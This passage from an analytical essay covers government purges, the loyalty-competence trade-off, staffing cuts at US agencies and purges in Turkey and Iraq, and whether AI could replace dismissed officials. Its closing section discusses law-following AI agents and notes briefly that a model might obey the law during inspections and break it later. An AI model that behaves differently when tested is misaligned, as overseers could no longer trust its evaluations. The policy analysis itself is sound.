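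People who leave have less reason to stay silent, so in Kuran's terms their threshold for speaking out is lower. Sheri Mecklenburg, a federal prosecutor, led a case against anti-ICE protesters that later collapsed. She then resigned and published a letter accusing her politically appointed boss of pushing the case over her objections.

Monitoring can also provoke the leaks it is meant to prevent. Federal employees described the fear of surveillance to CNN, and someone sent the network a screenshot of the State Department's notice.

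Quiet non-compliance is the hardest response to detect. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Chase Thiel and colleagues report that monitored American workers were more likely to ignore instructions and to work slowly on purpose. This could be because unhappy workplaces monitor more, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people. Those told they were under surveillance cheated more on a task. The researchers think monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct. An official who reacts this way can ask for another legal review or put the file at the bottom of the pile. She needn't write anything critical, and her messages will look like those of someone with too much work.

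## Lost state capacity and whether AI can replace purged staff

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out decisions through its staff, records and procedures. It falls when officials stall, resign or lose their jobs, so leaders have had a reason to keep skilled officials they don't trust. AI would weaken that reason if it could do those officials' work.

### Why rulers choose less able subordinates

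Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) explain in *Dictators and their Viziers* why a ruler might prefer a mediocre adviser. In their model, a dictator's enemies may try to recruit his chief minister, or vizier. A competent vizier is useful because he can tell dangerous enemies from harmless ones, but he can also work out which plots are worth joining.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that half of all plots are strong and succeed 80% of the time if the vizier joins, while the rest are weak and succeed 10% of the time. He gets 10 from a successful plot, nothing from a failed one and 5 from staying loyal. A vizier who can't tell the plots apart expects 4.5 from joining, so he stays loyal. An able vizier can tell them apart, and he joins every strong plot because he expects 8 from it. The dictator would have to pay him more than 8 to keep him loyal.

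Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, sacrifice competence for loyalty. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, derives a similar result from the premise that able subordinates have better prospects if the dictator falls. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes a ruler less likely to fall but gives him more to lose if he does, so he cares even more about loyalty.

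These models describe people close enough to a ruler to help overthrow him. A tax examiner can't do that, so a ruler gains little safety by replacing a competent examiner with an incompetent one. At lower levels, rulers more often choose between officials who share their aims and officials who know the job.

### What political alignment and staff turnover do to services

Leaders have some reason to want staff who agree with them. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They examined about a million contracts handled by more than 15,000 procurement officers, comparing the same officer's work under presidents of her own party and under other presidents. Political misalignment raised cost overruns by about 1% of a contract's initial value, or 6% of the average overrun.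 It also increased delays on longer contracts. The effect on costs was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

Misaligned officers did not have heavier workloads, harder contracts or worse promotion prospects. Spenkuch and colleagues think morale is the likely explanation, because federal employees reported making more effort when they probably shared the president's party. That evidence is indirect because the survey was anonymous, so the researchers had to estimate respondents' politics from their department, sex and minority status.

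On a $10 million contract, misalignment would cost about $100,000. Replacing the officer would save money only if the newcomer's inexperience cost less than that. Misalignment may matter more among officials who draft rules or argue cases, but their performance is much harder to measure.

Evidence from Brazil suggests that replacing staff can make public services worse. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) compared municipalities where a new party narrowly won the mayor's office with those where the ruling party narrowly held on. Such close results depend largely on luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. In an earlier draft, Akhtari and colleagues report that replacements of headmasters and teachers rose sharply after a new party took over. Test scores in municipal schools were then 0.05–0.08 standard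 deviations lower, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 47th or 48th.

Scores did not fall in local schools that the municipality didn't run, so a wider upheaval in the area probably didn't cause the fall. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), a replication, reproduced the main results. But new mayors may also have changed how they ran the schools, so the new staff may not explain the whole fall.

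### Iraqi schools and Turkish courts

Iraq lost far more staff at once. The journalist Rajiv Chandrasekaran writes in *Imperial Life in the Emerald City* (2006) that de-Baathification left some schools in Sunni areas with only one or two teachers. The American authorities had to reinstate many of the dismissed teachers. The effect of de-Baathification on the ministries is harder to isolate, because looters had stripped most of their buildings weeks earlier and an invasion had just removed the government.

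After the coup attempt, Turkey's government removed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors, roughly a quarter of the total. It then hired enough new ones to expand the judiciary from about 15,000 to 21,000. Reuters calculated in 2020 that at least 45% of the 21,000 had three years' experience or less. The purge only partly explains this inexperience, because the expansion alone would have brought in about 6,000 novices.

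These new judges faced a flood of coup cases that would have strained even an experienced judiciary. Litigants probably suffered from the judges' inexperience, but the government may not have minded, because a new judge who has seen the state jail her predecessors has a strong reason to rule as it expects.

### American agencies after the 2025 cuts

The American evidence is more detailed, but it mostly measures the harm from losing many staff quickly, because few of those who left in 2025 are known to have lost their jobs through a loyalty test.

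By January 2026 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 28% fewer staff than a year earlier, even after filling about 2,000 posts, according to TIGTA (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. About a third of the revenue agents, who audit taxpayers, had left. Yet the IRS processed about 139 million returns in the 2026 filing season, and most people got their refunds on time. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026) cites better technology as a main reason.

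Taxpayers who needed help from a person did worse. IRS staff answered 21% of calls, down from 25% the year before, and the average time on hold rose from 8 minutes to 14. When the agency froze a refund over suspected identity theft, the taxpayer had to call a line where staff answered only 19% of calls. Victims of identity theft waited about 20 months for the IRS to resolve their cases, but that delay began before the cuts.

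The IRS also started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. Audit revenue fell 35%, according to Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Total enforcement revenue fell only 5%, or almost $5 billion, because most of it comes from collecting unpaid balances, as Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* explains. Treasury officials say enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026. Audits can take years, so further losses may appear later.

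The cuts also followed a hiring wave, which raised the number of audit and collection staff from 20,098 to 27,217 in fiscal 2024. A year later the number had fallen to 19,612. Some of the people who left were probably recent recruits with little experience.

The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, says its average telephone wait, by its preferred measure, fell from 27.9 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 15.9 in 2025. It credits technology and staffing decisions (Social Security Administration, 2025). But this measure counts anyone who immediately asks for a callback as having waited zero minutes. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that callbacks took almost two hours on average, while people who stayed on the line waited 59 minutes. The agency's inspector general gave no comparable figures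 for the previous year, so it is unclear how much actual waits improved. The agency had also moved more than 1,000 employees to the phones while its field offices were short of staff.

### Lost people and lost money

When a government cuts staff and budgets together, it is hard to tell which cut did the damage. Cases where staff are put on paid leave help separate the effects of the two cuts, because the agency still pays their salaries and loses only their work.

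In March 2025 the Department of Education put 299 of the 575 staff in its Office for Civil Rights on leave. According to GAO's *Department of Education* (2026), the department may have spent up to $38 million on staff who weren't working before it recalled them that December. Officials said the office had kept up without them, but also that they were needed to help with existing complaints. From March to September the office resolved over 7,000 complaints, about 90% of them by dismissal. It may have dismissed most of them properly, so the total is weak evidence of the quality of the work. Courts had blocked the layoffs, so the recall doesn't prove that the department regretted them.

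Other agencies paid for absent staff too. Public Citizen, an advocacy group opposed to the cuts, estimates in *$11 Billion Resignation Program* that the government paid people at least $11 billion not to work under the deferred resignation offer. The State Department's inspector general found that the government was spending $3.2 million every two weeks on leave for employees who had received layoff notices the year before, according to Newhouse's *Cut first, measure later* (2026).

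Agencies then hired for some of the same jobs. The Partnership for Public Service matched 20,557 people who took the resignation offer with later hires in the same occupation and the same part of an agency. The new hires started 1.4 grades lower on average, and about 63% had never worked for the federal government, MeriTalk reports. Agencies hired 8,642 of them before the employees they were matched with had formally left.

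OPM replies in *Last Year’s Workforce Reductions Were Real* that these hires amount to less than 15% of the 139,928 people who took the offer, and that even that figure is probably too high because the job categories are broad. Agencies did leave most of the posts empty, but they were under a hiring freeze, so an empty post doesn't show that the work wasn't needed.

The clearest reversal came at the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research agency. Its staff fell from 191 to 30, leaving several offices with nobody to carry out research that Congress requires, according to AACRAO's *Inspector General Report Investigates Full Scope of DOGE Cuts at ED* (2026). Newhouse's *Rehired researchers, restored contracts* (2026) reports that the agency later rehired researchers and restored contracts.

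### When these costs restrain an incumbent

Some losses from a purge are noticed sooner than others. People notice the next morning when a school has no teachers, and Turkey's government noticed its shortage of pilots within weeks because it needed them to fight. Hardly anyone complains when a tax audit doesn't happen, and the person who would have owed money benefits.

The damage from some cuts may appear only in a disaster, by which time the leader responsible may have left office. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) and *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response* (Newhouse, 2026) describe two such cases.

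Incumbents can also choose who is harmed by staff cuts. OPM says the deferred resignation offer excluded posts in national security, immigration enforcement and public safety from the outset. Other groups have less influence. Housing organisations told the GAO that they now find it harder to reach staff at the housing department (Newhouse, 2026, *HUD’s staffing cuts hurt certain housing services, watchdog finds*).

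A government can hide some of the damage by changing its statistics. In mid-2025 the Social Security Administration stopped publishing callback waits, to avoid discouraging callers, its commissioner said. He later told Congress that waits had fallen to under five minutes, according to Rep. John Larson's *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics*, but that figure would also hide some of the damage if it left out callback waits.

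An incumbent's fear that services will fail probably protects soldiers and pension clerks from a purge more than it protects auditors and civil rights lawyers. AI that could do the work of purged staff would weaken that protection most for the soldiers and pension clerks.

### Which official work AI can do

By late 2026, the best AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Official work is more varied:

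| Kind of work | What AI can do | Where people are still needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine processing | Read forms, answer common questions, sort cases | Cases that don't fit the rules |
| Expert judgment | Research law, analyse data, draft decisions | Checking facts outside the file, taking responsibility for trade-offs |
| Tacit knowledge | Search old files and emails | Knowledge that departed staff never wrote down |
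| Physical presence | Analyse images and sensor readings | Most inspections, arrests and disaster relief |
| Legal authority | Prepare documents for signature | Decisions that the law reserves for an official |

Automation has gone furthest in routine processing. At the Social Security Administration, it handled 37% of calls in fiscal 2025, slightly more than employees did. Nearly 3 million callers a month used it, compared with 300,000 the year before. But the agency doesn't survey these callers afterwards, so it doesn't know how many got the help they needed. The IRS's successful filing season also depended on electronic filing and other systems built over many years. That season shows that software can do routine work, but not that a government can dismiss staff first and then replace them with AI.

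The AI tool that DOGE used to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel was a poor substitute for expert judgment. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the tool read only the opening pages of each contract and valued some at $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000. Today's models would make far fewer such errors. But the tool also had to judge which services the department's own staff could take over, and even an excellent model would need information about what those staff could do.

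Tacit knowledge is easiest to save before people leave. An agency could have an AI system interview its experts about how they handle unusual cases, but people who expect to be purged have little reason to cooperate. Physical work is even harder to replace with AI. The Partnership found 54 cities where the Agriculture Department advertised for food safety inspectors in 2025 and an inspector later took the resignation offer.

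Requiring an authorized official to sign decisions protects fewer jobs than it might seem to, because one loyal official can sign thousands of AI-drafted documents. Lawmakers can also remove the signature requirement. American tax law, for example, requires a supervisor to approve many penalties personally in writing but exempts those a computer calculates automatically.

A purge also removes people for supposed disloyalty, whatever work they do. Suppose AI can replace 60 of an office's 100 staff. If the incumbent dismisses 60 people for disloyalty, and they are spread evenly across the office, he loses 24 of the 40 people AI can't replace.

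### Whether AI removes the brake on purges

AI can make a purge easier even if it does the dismissed officials' work less well, as long as it keeps the damage below the level at which supporters complain. An incumbent who can use AI to pay pensions on time may be willing to lose audits, inspections and candid advice. As AI improves at expert work, he could do without more officials and would have less reason to choose their replacements carefully.

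But a government can lose the people it needs to use AI, as the IRS did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would help make up for the agency's staff losses. The GAO later found that IRS units had cut employees who supported AI, leaving "skills gaps" that could greatly affect the agency's use of AI, FedScoop reports. The agency's technology department shrank by 42% in a year, as about 2,500 people left and more than 1,100 moved to other work, according to FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump*.

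A leader who replaces 10,000 clerks with a system that 50 engineers maintain depends much more on each engineer than he did on any clerk. This is Egorov and Sonin's problem again, because the engineers who are skilled enough to run the system are also the best placed to sabotage it. An openly available model would free him from suppliers that might refuse to help, but he would then need more engineers of his own to retrain it.

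The American record so far partly supports both sides. Routine services mostly survived large staff losses, which should worry anyone who expected a purge to fail quickly. But IRS telephone service got worse, audits fell, and agencies rehired staff, which suggests the government still needed many of the people it had lost.

### Building government AI to follow the law

If AI replaces officials, it matters whether it would refuse an illegal order, as some of them would have. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law, so that they would refuse an illegal instruction even if following it would serve the person in charge. Speaking to Lawfare, O'Keefe contrasted such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is perfectly loyal and willing to break the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that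 the government should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them official power.

The proposal extends an old rule about people to AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency assumes someone who acts for another must still obey the law, so an employer can't escape the law by delegating. In a purge, a law-following AI agent should refuse to send dismissal letters that a judge has blocked, or to compile a file on employees' private political speech if doing so would breach the Privacy Act.

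But a law-following AI may have to follow unjust laws. A commenter on the online essay *Law-Following AI 3* objects that such a system would have handed Jews to the Nazis. Turkey's emergency decrees had the force of law, so a law-following agent might have processed every dismissal. A purely obedient agent would have done the same, but a law-following one would at least force a leader to change the law openly first.

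A more common difficulty is that the law is disputed. The Justice Department argued that the Constitution let it fire Maurene Comey, and a judge did not rule otherwise until October 2026. An AI agent that accepted the department's interpretation would have sent the email firing her. An agent that refused whenever lawyers disagreed could stop an elected government from doing many lawful things, and would give its designers considerable power over policy.

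*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws rely on human concepts, such as intent, that don't transfer easily to AI. In purges, the intent that matters is often that of the person instructing the AI. Searching an employee's expense claims may be lawful if a manager suspects fraud and unlawful if he wants to punish her for her politics. An agent that sees only the request can't tell his motive, though it could ask for a reason and record the answer.

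Testing is also difficult because a model might obey the law during inspections and break it later. An incumbent planning a purge is unlikely to choose a system that might refuse to help. Congress would have to require law-following AI and pay for independent inspectors to test it while officials who could report that someone had switched it off were still in their jobs.
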